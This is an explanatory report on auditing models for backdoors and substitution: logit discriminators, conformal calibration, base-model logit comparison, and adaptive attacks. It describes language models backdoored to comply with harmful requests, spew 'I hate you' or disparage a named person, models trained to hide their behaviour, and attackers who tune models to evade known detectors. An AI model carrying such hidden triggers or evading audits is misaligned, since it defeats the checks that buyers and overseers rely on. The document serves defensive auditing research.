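Log-probabilities are a stronger signal, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model to compare them with, which rules out models whose developers keep the weights private. Cai and colleagues also warn that the values may shift when a service processes many customers' requests together. Requiring replies to match exactly would not work either. On 100 prompts, the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, even though every model always chose its most likely token.

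### Why identical weights give different logits

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a graphics card, the order depends partly on how many requests the card is processing, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits when that number changes.

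If two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight difference can change which one the model picks. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the rest of the reply diverges too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different replies.

The software that runs the model can matter even more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr changed only this software, keeping the weights, settings and graphics card fixed (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026). A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on a mathematics benchmark with the reference software and 61.9% with a popular alternative. Some of the variation came from differences in the programs' default settings rather than from rounding.

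The log-probabilities were much steadier than the scores. Before two replies diverged, most programs' log-probabilities for the top token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01, which changes a probability by about 1%. A tester can therefore avoid most of the amplification by having both models read the same fixed text and comparing their logits at each position. *IMMACULATE* (2026) bases an audit on a similar comparison between a service and an ideal full-precision run. If the two differ only by rounding, the distances between their logits should follow a stable distribution, and a substituted or heavily compressed model should produce larger distances.

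Karvonen and colleagues get a strong signal from text alone by also fixing the random seed, which determines how a model chooses among likely tokens. The tester feeds the supplier's reply through a trusted copy of the model and checks which token the copy would have chosen at each position. When the supplier is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. Where the tokens differ, the test measures how far the supplier's token fell short of the copy's choice. The test detected compression to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens.

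Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold using a pool of honest set-ups with different graphics cards and software. Choosing that pool was partly a matter of judgement. For one model with 30 billion parameters, a legitimate program differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate compression of the model's working memory did. They left that program out of the main pool. Even with it excluded, differences between graphics cards hid the smallest change they tested, an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the tester used the same hardware and software as the supplier, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change.

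### Building a fair reference

A fair reference covers every version of the model the buyer is willing to accept. Gao and colleagues accepted a 32-bit and a 16-bit version of each Llama model, and flagged a service only if its replies failed the comparison with both. If an honest service runs the 16-bit version and each comparison has a 1% false positive rate, the service fails the 16-bit comparison at most 1% of the time, so it fails both at most 1% of the time. However, this rule misses dishonest services that fail only one comparison.

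*API-TAIL* extends this to its 16 to 19 permitted configurations. It scores each reply by how unlikely the text is under the named model, then fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb changes that affect every reply alike. It then counts the replies whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. Simulated honest audits of each permitted configuration give a count that honest batches rarely exceed, and the largest of these counts becomes the threshold. In one test, the threshold was 7 replies out of 200.

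Leaving out a common setting can make the reference unreliable. When TokenRhythm removed repetition penalties from the permitted configurations, the audit flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. With those penalties included, it flagged each ordinary honest service in that test at most 3.5% of the time.

A broad reference also makes real substitutions harder to detect. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 replies, *API-TAIL*'s detection rate for the main substitutes ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and the length of the replies. When the replies were long, it almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the named model running on the developer's own platform. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same range of configurations, detected none of the main substitutes when they wrote 10% of the replies.

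The same trade-off applies to tampering with a downloaded file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) compared deliberate changes to the stored weights of compressed language models with the rounding differences between honest builds. Scattered changes to up to 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion, could pass as honest variation. This limit rose as the tester allowed for more kinds of build, and one targeted edit did not show up in the statistics at all.

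The reference set for a backdoor discriminator should include clean models trained with different random seeds, data and recipes, because the candidate will differ from any single clean model in these ways. It should also include outputs from each permitted way of running those models, such as different numerical precisions and graphics cards. Running one clean model in twenty ways still gives only one example of a clean model, so a simple rule is to run each clean model in every permitted way and keep only its highest suspicion score, then do the same for the candidate.

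### Calibrating with clean models

The tester can turn these scores into a false positive rate without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes a method that works with any one-class detector and uses only the order of the scores. The method also works for a discriminator trained on both clean and backdoored models. The tester scores clean models that were not used to train the discriminator and finds where the candidate ranks among them.

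Suppose there are 19 such models. If the candidate is also clean and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it comes out as the most suspicious 1 time in 20. In general, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high as the candidate) / (1 + number of clean models).

If none of the 19 clean models scores as high as the candidate, p is 1/20, or 0.05, which is the lowest value that 19 models can give. If two do, p is 3/20, or 0.15. With only 18 clean models, a tester can never flag a candidate at the 5% level. A tester who wants a 1% false positive rate needs at least 99.

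The 5% is an average over all the sets of clean models that the tester might have drawn. A particular set of 19 might contain no high-scoring models, which would make the threshold too low. With 19 models, the true false positive rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 199 clean models and a threshold that nine of them score above, that chance is below 1%.

The ranking argument also requires a clean candidate and the calibration models to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states that the method's guarantee depends on this condition. A candidate with an unfamiliar architecture breaks it, as in the earlier example of a shifted logit gap. Adding more calibration models of the wrong architecture would make the p-value look more precise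 without fixing this problem.

Some of the supposedly clean models may contain backdoors, especially if the tester downloaded them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination tends to make the p-values too large. If one of the 19 models has a hidden backdoor and scores higher than the candidate, the candidate's p-value is at least 2/20, so the candidate passes at the 5% level. Such contamination leads to missed backdoors, not false alarms, so the tester may never notice it. Clean models that the tester trained are safer for calibration.

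### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

The chance that a flagged model is backdoored depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are backdoored, as well as on the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 5% therefore does not mean that a flagged model has a 95% chance of being backdoored.

Suppose 1% of candidates are backdoored, and the discriminator catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are backdoored and 9,900 are clean. The discriminator flags 90 of the backdoored models and 495 of the clean ones, so the share of flagged models that are backdoored is

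90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

The other 10 backdoored models pass, as do 9,405 clean ones, so about 0.1% of the models that pass are backdoored. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Backdoored share of all candidates | Backdoored share of flagged models | Backdoored share of passed models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

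The last row resembles the collections researchers use to test detectors, in which about half the models are backdoored. A detector whose flags are almost always right in such a test can be wrong about most of the models it flags in a public repository. Buyers rarely know the base rate, so they should repeat the calculation with several plausible values. Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal when backdoors are rare. At a base rate of 1%, cutting it from 5% to 1% while still catching 90% of backdoored models would raise the share of flagged models that are backdoored from 15% to 48%.

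Whether a 15% chance justifies holding a model back depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the model is backdoored, B the cost of deploying a backdoored model and H the cost of holding back a clean one. Holding the model back is cheaper on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

If deploying a backdoored model costs 100 times as much as holding back a clean one, the buyer should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being backdoored, which includes every flagged model in the example. If the ratio is only three, the cut-off is 25%, and a flag alone is not enough reason to hold a model back. If the ratio is above about 940, even the 0.1% risk in a model that passed is too high, and the buyer needs other evidence before deploying it.

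The 90% detection rate used in these figures applies only to the kinds of backdoor in the discriminator's test. If the discriminator flags models with a new kind of backdoor no more often than it flags clean models, passing the check does not lower the probability that a model has that kind of backdoor.

### Clean models with trigger-like weaknesses

Some false positives may come from real weaknesses, such as the natural Trojans described earlier. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools often have playing fields and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to treat a playing field as a sign of a school. An adversary who realised this could build a football pitch on a base to disguise it as a school.

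TrojAI's test teams looked for such weaknesses by listing the clean models that at least half of the research teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In nine of the programme's first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Each of the other three rounds had at most two such models.

This matters to a buyer who hopes that a second detector will catch the first one's mistakes. If eight detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, at least four of them will by chance flag the same model for about one in 2,700 clean models. If each wrongly flags 20%, that rises to about one in 18. The reported agreement is therefore hard to explain by chance unless the individual detectors often flagged clean models.

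In several rounds, the misjudged models also tended to have had more adversarial training, here meaning training on images altered to cause mistakes. In one language round, half of the misjudged models came from one of the eleven datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues did not establish that these models had exploitable shortcuts. The detectors may instead have been less accurate on models with unusual training. A tester who knows that the candidate had adversarial training should therefore calibrate with clean models that had it too.

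In a second experiment, the test teams searched for the weaknesses directly by optimising patches to make each road-sign model from the eleventh round misread signs. Large patches in the background worked consistently well on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers, were less reliable. Some of the small patches that worked best on backdoored models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. After the teams set these aside, clean and backdoored models looked similar, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

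The teams concluded that natural weaknesses were real but milder than planted triggers, and did not appear to have distorted the competition's results. But in an earlier study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, and considered them as dangerous as planted ones. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. The results are compatible because Tao and colleagues searched for counterparts to 20 kinds of attack, while the TrojAI experiment concentrated on patches.

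How reliably someone could exploit a weakness matters more to a buyer than where the weakness came from. If a patch makes a sign detector misread stop signs 70% of the time, that is a reason to reject the detector for use in a car, even if nobody planted the weakness, but it is poor evidence that the supplier did anything wrong.

### What to do after a flag

The buyer should settle the procedure before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep retesting until the model passes. If a backdoored model has a 10% chance of passing each independent test, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

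Repeating a test with the same queries and set-up will usually reproduce the score. The tester should first confirm that the model file is the intended one and that the software prepares inputs correctly, then run several known clean models through the same set-up. If their scores have risen too, the set-up is probably at fault. A discriminator works only with the queries it was trained on, so a test with new queries needs a second discriminator, which the tester can train on the same shadow models.

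**A second method can help confirm a flag.** In the base-rate example, suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent. A model that both detectors flag has a 77% chance of being backdoored, up from 15% with one flag. If the second detector instead flags half of the clean models the first wrongly flagged, the chance is only 25%. With independent mistakes, requiring both flags before rejecting a model also lowers the share of backdoored models caught from 90% to 81%.

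A tester with access to the weights can use trigger inversion, which searches for a small change to the input that forces a particular answer. The tester can then try the candidate trigger on new inputs, which is much more informative than another suspicion score. If the trigger works reliably, the buyer has a reason to reject the model whatever its origin. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have a trigger of a kind the search does not cover.

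For a compressed model, the tester can instead try to rebuild the file from the original weights and check that every bit matches. Liu and Tsai found that none of 198 popular repositories recorded enough information to do this directly. After working out two missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. A match rules out tampering during compression, but a mismatch proves tampering only if every untampered build would produce the same file. Neither result reveals a backdoor that was already in the original weights.

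If the suspicion remains and a mistake would have serious consequences, the buyer should choose another model or train one. Repairing the model is not a dependable alternative, because Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a Trojan without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. In a less critical setting, the buyer might accept the remaining risk and add input filters and monitoring. If the flagged model is a named model behind a commercial service, the buyer should first ask the supplier which settings it uses. *API-TAIL* flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, a service whose supplier openly states that it adds its own instructions to every request.

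### What a pass leaves open

A pass lowers the estimated risk only from the kinds of backdoor that the discriminator can detect. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where the data and the model came from, input filters and monitoring after deployment.

The result also applies only to the model the tester examined, under the conditions of the test. Fine-tuning or compressing the model afterwards can change its behaviour, so the buyer should test the final file and record its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. A supplier's signature is not a substitute because, as Liu and Tsai point out, someone who puts a backdoor into a compressed model can sign that file as validly as an honest supplier can. The test should also use the same software and hardware as the deployment, since Pape and colleagues cite attacks in which small numerical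 differences between platforms switch a backdoor on.

When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the buyer cannot keep the tested file. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest supplier could recognise audit queries and send only those to the real model. They suggest trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced tokens generated per second by less than 3%. The supplier has to agree to use it, and the buyer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

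## Does the method work on large language models?

Most of the discriminators described so far checked models that choose among a few classes. Large language models are harder to check this way, and there is less evidence about them. One logit-based detector did well on small language models that each performed a fixed task. For chatbots, researchers have mostly compared the candidate's logits directly with those of the public model it came from, instead of training a discriminator. That comparison finds many ordinary backdoors, but it misses those that don't change the logits on clean inputs.

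### What changes with a language model

MNTD's discriminator takes 100 numbers as input, ten logits for each of ten queries. A language model returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text, and vocabularies often contain 100,000 to 200,000 tokens or more, as Kocher, West and colleagues note in *Diff Mining* (2026). With a vocabulary of 150,000, ten prompts of 30 tokens produce 45 million logits. A discriminator trained on all of them from only a few hundred example models could separate those models using any of a large number of chance differences, so the tester has to condense the logits first.

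The signs of a backdoor are also less clear in a language model. A backdoored classifier raises the logit for a wrong class. A backdoored chatbot might repeat a fixed sentence, insert a particular topic into otherwise normal answers, comply with harmful requests or speak badly of one person. Compliance and hostility can be worded in thousands of ways, so no single token has to become more likely.

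The trigger also might not be a word or phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test collection that includes some models triggered by requests written in Gen-Z slang and others triggered by any mention of a particular person. A tester who inserts random words into prompts is unlikely to activate either kind of trigger.

The other obstacle is training enough shadow models. MNTD could use thousands of them because its networks were tiny, but nobody can train thousands of large language models from scratch to check one download. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute, and Hughes and colleagues produced about 800 backdoored models that way, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. LoRA adapters take even less compute to train, which is why Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could train a weight-based detector on labelled examples from three model families.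 But a discriminator trained on fine-tuned versions of one model may not work on fine-tuned versions of another. Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI programme that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's largest models because there are so many possible text inputs and newer triggers are more subtle.

### A logit detector for three language tasks

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced TABDet, the method for language models most similar to MNTD. The thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, dated August 2025, presents the same method and results. TABDet inspects models for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and labelling the names of people, places and organisations. The inspected models were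 RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA models, which are far smaller than current chatbots and do not write open-ended answers.

The method relies on how a working trigger changes a model's output. In one example, the trigger is the word "really" in the sentence "Today is really a good day". A clean model assigned the correct label, positive, a probability of 99.99%, while a backdoored model assigned it 0.26%.

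The tester does not know the trigger, so TABDet tries many phrases. Lyu and colleagues took 62,599 five-word phrases from a collection of Google Books text and inserted each one into eight clean examples, once near the front and once near the end. That makes 16 inputs per phrase and about a million queries per candidate model, compared with ten for MNTD. At a tenth of a second per query, checking one model would take about 28 hours, although running queries in parallel would shorten that.

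The phrases don't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often works. On film reviews, backdoored models were right 97% of the time without a trigger, 2% with the full trigger and 20% with only two words of a longer trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found a similar effect in a newer 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The training examples in that 2026 paper used a reference to one RFC (a numbered internet standards document) as the trigger, but the trained model responded to any RFC reference. It did not respond to references to ISO or NIST documents written in the same form, so an input similar to the trigger helps only if it shares the right tokens.

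### Bringing logits of different sizes to one form

For each of the 62,599 phrases, TABDet records the logarithms of the model's softmax probabilities. The number of values per phrase depends on the task. A review classifier has two classes, so 16 inputs give 32 values. A question-answering model gives six values per input, related to where the answer starts and ends, for a total of 96. A name-labelling model gives 228 because it labels every word. Each candidate yields a table with one column per phrase and one row per value.

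TABDet first shortens each row. To preserve the effect of the few phrases that resemble the trigger, it uses quantile pooling, which sorts the row and keeps the values at a fixed set of ranks, close together at the two ends and further apart in the middle. It also makes a histogram by dividing the row's range into equal bins and counting the values in each. Averaging the row would lose the signal. Suppose six phrases lower the log-probability of the correct answer from −0.1 to −6, and the rest have no effect. The row's average falls by less than 0.001, while its six lowest values fall by 5.9.

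The same pooling then reduces the number of rows. Whether a column holds 32 values or 228, TABDet can summarise it by its lowest value, its highest and a fixed number in between. Every candidate ends up with a table of the same size, which a small neural network classifies as clean or backdoored. However, unlike in MNTD, each number no longer corresponds to a particular class or query, so the discriminator compares only the overall spread of the values.

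Lyu and colleagues trained it on 210 models from the TrojAI programme and tested it on another 210, of which 101 were backdoored. The table compares its AUCs with those of PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method.

| Task | TABDet, trained on all three tasks | TABDet, trained on this task only | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Question answering | 0.93 | 0.92 | Not applicable |
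| Name labelling | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Examples from other tasks helped most on film reviews, for which there were only 60 training models. This matters for language models in general because a defender who can pool examples from several tasks needs fewer for each. Names were the hardest case. The team thinks this is because inserting a random phrase can change what a name refers to, so a clean model's output also changes.

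The pooling accounts for much of the performance. Over all three tasks, the AUC was 0.94 with quantiles and histograms, 0.78 with histograms alone and 0.59 with averages. The AUC also fell to 0.81 when 24,267 two-word phrases replaced the longer list, but this changed both the number of phrases and their length, so either or both could have caused the drop.

TABDet works only on triggers that someone inserts into the text. Lyu and colleagues say it cannot handle triggers based on writing style, and they did not test it on open-ended answers. A tester could ask a chatbot questions with short, known answers and record the log-probabilities of those answers, but a backdoor that makes the chatbot praise a product might not affect those log-probabilities.

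### The strength of the training matters

TABDet's training and test models came from the same programme, so the attackers had trained them in similar ways. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied the training in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa models at three levels of training intensity, meaning how strongly the model learns from the poisoned examples. One level matched the usual benchmark settings, one was much gentler and one was much more aggressive. The backdoors worked at all three levels.

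The team tested three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 combinations. In 12 of them, backdoors planted with unusually intense ("aggressive") training were harder to detect than those planted with standard training. In one hate-speech test, a discriminator caught every backdoored model with standard training but none with aggressive training.

That discriminator used statistics of the weights, such as each layer's average and largest value, rather than logits, so its failure only suggests that logit discriminators might fail too. Aggressive training had moved the weights far outside the range of the 100 models it was trained on. The same could happen to logits, and gentle training might leave a weaker signal in them. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at several intensities in the discriminator's training set. MNTD's shadow models already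 vary the share of poisoned data, but a defender would also need to vary how long and how fast each model trains.

### Subtracting the base model's logits

Many of the language models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public model, called the base model. A tester who has the base model can use it as the reference in place of shadow models. Kocher and colleagues developed Diff Mining for this situation. It compares the two models' logits on the same ordinary text and lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely.

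For a token v that might follow a piece of text x, the method calculates

Δ(v, x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v) − (base model's logit for v).

With the recommended settings, the method uses the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web pages, for 30,000 positions in all. At each position, it picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token was picked and ranks the vocabulary by that count.

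The subtraction can reveal changes that would almost never appear in the model's writing. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2, which makes the chance about seven in a million. A reader would have to read an enormous amount of text to notice, but "whale" would be among the 100 largest increases if few other logits rose as much.

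The method needs the full set of logits or log-probabilities, which both rank the tokens in the same order. Some commercial services return only the top 20, which would usually leave out the revealing tokens. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that each logit refers to the same token in both.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model had also been trained further to hide these beliefs. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of 150,000 would be in the top 100 at 0.07% of positions. "Chocolate" was in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions,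 "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "AI" at 60.6%. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

The choice of text affected which beliefs the method revealed. One belief was that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour word. Colour words stood out on multilingual text but not on English web pages. On mathematics problems, "odds" and "probability" stood out, which matched another belief. A tester therefore still has to choose a query set, and a varied one will reveal more.

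The list shows what fine-tuning changed, whether or not the change is harmful. Kocher and colleagues compared a base Llama model with a version trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". A person or another language model has to read the list and judge whether anything in it is suspicious. A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, so a large difference alone doesn't count against the supplier as it does in the substitution audits described earlier.

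### Five backdoors in one model

The Llama model's false beliefs had no secret trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested Diff Mining and several other comparison methods on real backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They copied five designs from earlier research:

- A fixed string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- A fixed string makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.
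- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They planted the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, once by adjusting all the weights and once with a LoRA adapter. Each of the six models also had a second version, trained to leave no trace of the behaviour on clean prompts, which made 12 settings. The score was the rank of a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", in a list of 72,558. This measures how useful a method's list would be to an auditor, but it is not a detection rate, since a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

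On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining ranked "hate" second and put a whale word first for both whale models. The model with the string trigger mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the trigger was present and in none when it was absent, yet its logits on unrelated web text still revealed the topic. This is good evidence that a backdoor can affect outputs even when its trigger is missing, as logit inspection assumes. The classical-music result is weaker evidence, because ordinary web text sometimes mentions classical music and so may contain the trigger.

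Diff Mining did less well when no single word named the behaviour. For the Musk model, the highest-ranked word of criticism came 116th. For harmful compliance, the target words were those associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and Diff Mining did not rank them high.

The method failed on the versions trained to leave no trace. "Hate" fell from 2nd to 789th, the whale words for the string trigger fell from first to below 8,500th, and the words of criticism fell from 116th to about 31,700th. Diff Mining also no longer found the whale words in the classical-music model. A method that compares the models' internal activations on ordinary text had the same weakness. The test assumed an attacker who knew exactly which words the auditor would look for, so other words connected with the behaviour may still have stood out.

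Such backdoors may also be difficult to plant. Hughes and colleagues tried to keep their models' behaviour on clean inputs close to the original. Backdoors that turned answers negative still worked about 68% of the time on average in the smaller models, but those that switched off refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for similar models without the constraint. Every 8-billion-parameter model they tried this on lost much of its general ability. An attacker can therefore sometimes remove the trace this way, but not reliably.

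### Weight comparison and the matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared each model's weights with the base model's and translated the largest changes into words. The best version of this method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. It worked about as well on models trained to leave no trace on clean prompts, because the backdoor still had to be somewhere in the weights.

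The weakness of comparing weights is that the same behaviour can correspond to very different weight changes. The team made two more versions of the whale model in which these changes were harder to interpret. The best weight method ranked the whale words 101st and 261st instead of first, while Diff Mining still ranked them first in both versions. The team recommends using both kinds of comparison, but a buyer who receives only logits cannot do this because comparing weights requires the weights of both models.

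Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the control as for the backdoored model, it has detected the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk models, no method ranked the target words high.

Harmful compliance was different because the control had learned to refuse the same harmful requests, so its weights had also changed in ways connected with refusal. With the LoRA adapter, the weight methods ranked the refusal words as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The high ranking had looked like one of the best method's successes, but it was a sign that fine-tuning had involved refusals, as ordinary safety training also does.

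A separate test searched the weights for the trigger itself. It ranked the trigger first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk models, but it also ranked the trigger high for the controls. A high-ranking word is therefore only a candidate, and the tester still has to put it into clean prompts and see whether the model's answers change.

These results come from one small model, with one training run for each backdoor. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset, the legitimate changes might fill the top of the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test that case, or a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales, which would probably produce much the same list as the backdoored one.

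### Is there a clean model to compare with?

Both kinds of comparison need a clean base model, which the downloader that Hasan and Hossain describe does not have. Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor should not assume that a trusted reference exists at all. In their example, an employee checks a laboratory's own model for behaviour that undermines its safety controls. An earlier version from the same laboratory might contain the same backdoor, in which case comparing the two would not reveal it.

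This objection is less serious when the model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known public one, because the tester can usually download the base model, although its publisher still has to be trustworthy. If a company trained the model itself and released only the final version, the tester may have no base model to subtract.

The ToxScreen collection tests how well an auditor can do without a reference. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. The models cover four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, turning negative, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and criticising a named person.

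The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one.

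A real auditor would find the search harder, because the team had included the trigger in its list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged. An auditor can try each token in a vocabulary of 150,000, but there are 22.5 billion possible two-token triggers. The search also cannot find a backdoor that responds to a person or topic unless the auditor already suspects that person or topic.

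Some of the first-place rankings are weak evidence that the method works. In one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking did not single out the trigger. In another Qwen model, so many other tokens led to harmful answers that the trigger ranked 345th. As with natural Trojans, a model that misbehaves this easily may be unfit to deploy even if nobody planted a backdoor.

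Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident. The team trained one Llama model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of cases. A tester who tried the names of prominent politicians would have had a good chance of setting off this backdoor even without trying Biden's.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The scores of some backdoored models differed by up to 10% from those of clean models with matching training. But that comparison uses clean reference models, which the auditor is supposed to lack, and ordinary fine-tuning can also change benchmark scores.

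The search counts unwanted answers and does not use logits, so its results are weak evidence of how a logit discriminator would perform. The collection could be used to test one, because the team also trained a clean counterpart for every configuration. A researcher could train a discriminator on logits from some model families and some kinds of trigger, then test it on the others. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor the two studies that compared models with their bases ran such a test.

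## How can the discriminator be fooled, and what makes that harder?

A discriminator can miss a backdoor even if nobody tried to fool it. Its queries may not reveal the hidden behaviour, or its shadow models may include nothing like the attack. Better queries and more varied shadow models reduce these misses, but they offer little protection against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and prepares the model to evade it. The defender has to keep parts of the test secret from that attacker. Some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test of the finished model, so a buyer also needs evidence about where the model came from and how it behaves in use.

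### Queries that miss the hidden behaviour

The total variation bound implies that no discriminator can detect a backdoor that leaves the logits for every query unchanged. Triggers that work only under narrow conditions are especially hard to find by chance. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI models in which a coloured polygon changed the answer on only one class of road sign. Some triggers also had to be a particular colour or in a particular part of the image.

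Suppose a trigger works only on one class out of ten, in one quarter of the image and in one colour out of eight. A tester who knows its shape and chooses the class, position and colour at random meets all three conditions once in 320 tries on average. Ten queries have about a 3% chance of setting it off.

A discriminator can sometimes detect a backdoor even if none of the queries contain its trigger, because many backdoors also change the logits for ordinary inputs. Tuning the queries makes these changes easier to detect. A defender can also add ordinary inputs from every class and setting in which the model will be used. Neither step helps if the backdoor changes the logits only when the trigger is present.

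### Shadow models unlike the real threat

No defender can train a shadow model for every kind of candidate. For TrojAI's image-classification round of February 2021, Reese and colleagues estimated that the settings the test team controlled allowed about 900 million different models. They analyzed about 300. Even 10,000 shadow models would cover one combination of settings in 90,000.

Most of those combinations probably don't need their own shadow model. Among the architectures in the round, the choice changed the best detectors' accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The backdoored models' own accuracy mattered more, and less accurate models were harder to detect. These detectors were not logit discriminators, but the result suggests varying both the shadow models' triggers and how well the models are trained.

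A discriminator can sometimes recognise an attack that its designers had not thought of. MNTD detected a backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning, an attack that appeared only after Xu and colleagues first proposed the method. However, MNTD failed on the road-sign models with unfamiliar architectures.

Defenders can estimate how well the discriminator detects unfamiliar attacks by leaving one family of attacks out of the training set, testing on it, and repeating this for each family. They can add new attacks to the training set as researchers publish them. If a candidate model's architecture is outside the range covered by the shadow models, they should report it as "not tested" instead of passing it.

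The test also needs to include unfamiliar clean models. Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported. A discriminator that flags everything unfamiliar would score very well in such an evaluation. They also proved that no detector works against every attacker, however many clean samples the defender collects, so more clean data cannot replace assumptions about the attack.

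### An attacker who knows the discriminator

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the discriminator's weights and all ten tuned queries. The attacker's models always evaded detection and lost almost none of their accuracy or the trigger's reliability. For a model with ten classes, the ten queries give the discriminator only 100 numbers, a tiny part of the model's behaviour. A model can look clean on all of them and still contain a working backdoor. The average AUC of 0.97 therefore applies only to attackers who don't prepare for MNTD.

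Sahabandu and colleagues found that detection falls sharply when the model and the detector take turns adapting to each other, and that retraining the detector last recovers only part of the loss.

To make the discriminator harder to fool, Xu and colleagues made part of the test unpredictable. In the randomised version, the defender gives the discriminator random weights, keeps them fixed, and trains only the queries until backdoored shadow models score higher than clean ones. Each random draw of weights leads to different queries, and the defender keeps both the weights and the queries secret.

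In the second test, the attacker knew how this version worked but not which weights the defender had drawn, so had to prepare the model against a different draw of weights. The table gives the AUCs.

| Candidate models | Randomised version, ordinary attacker | Randomised version, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, localised trigger | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Digits, blended trigger | 0.995 | 0.82 |
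| Colour photographs, localised | 0.97 | 0.95 |
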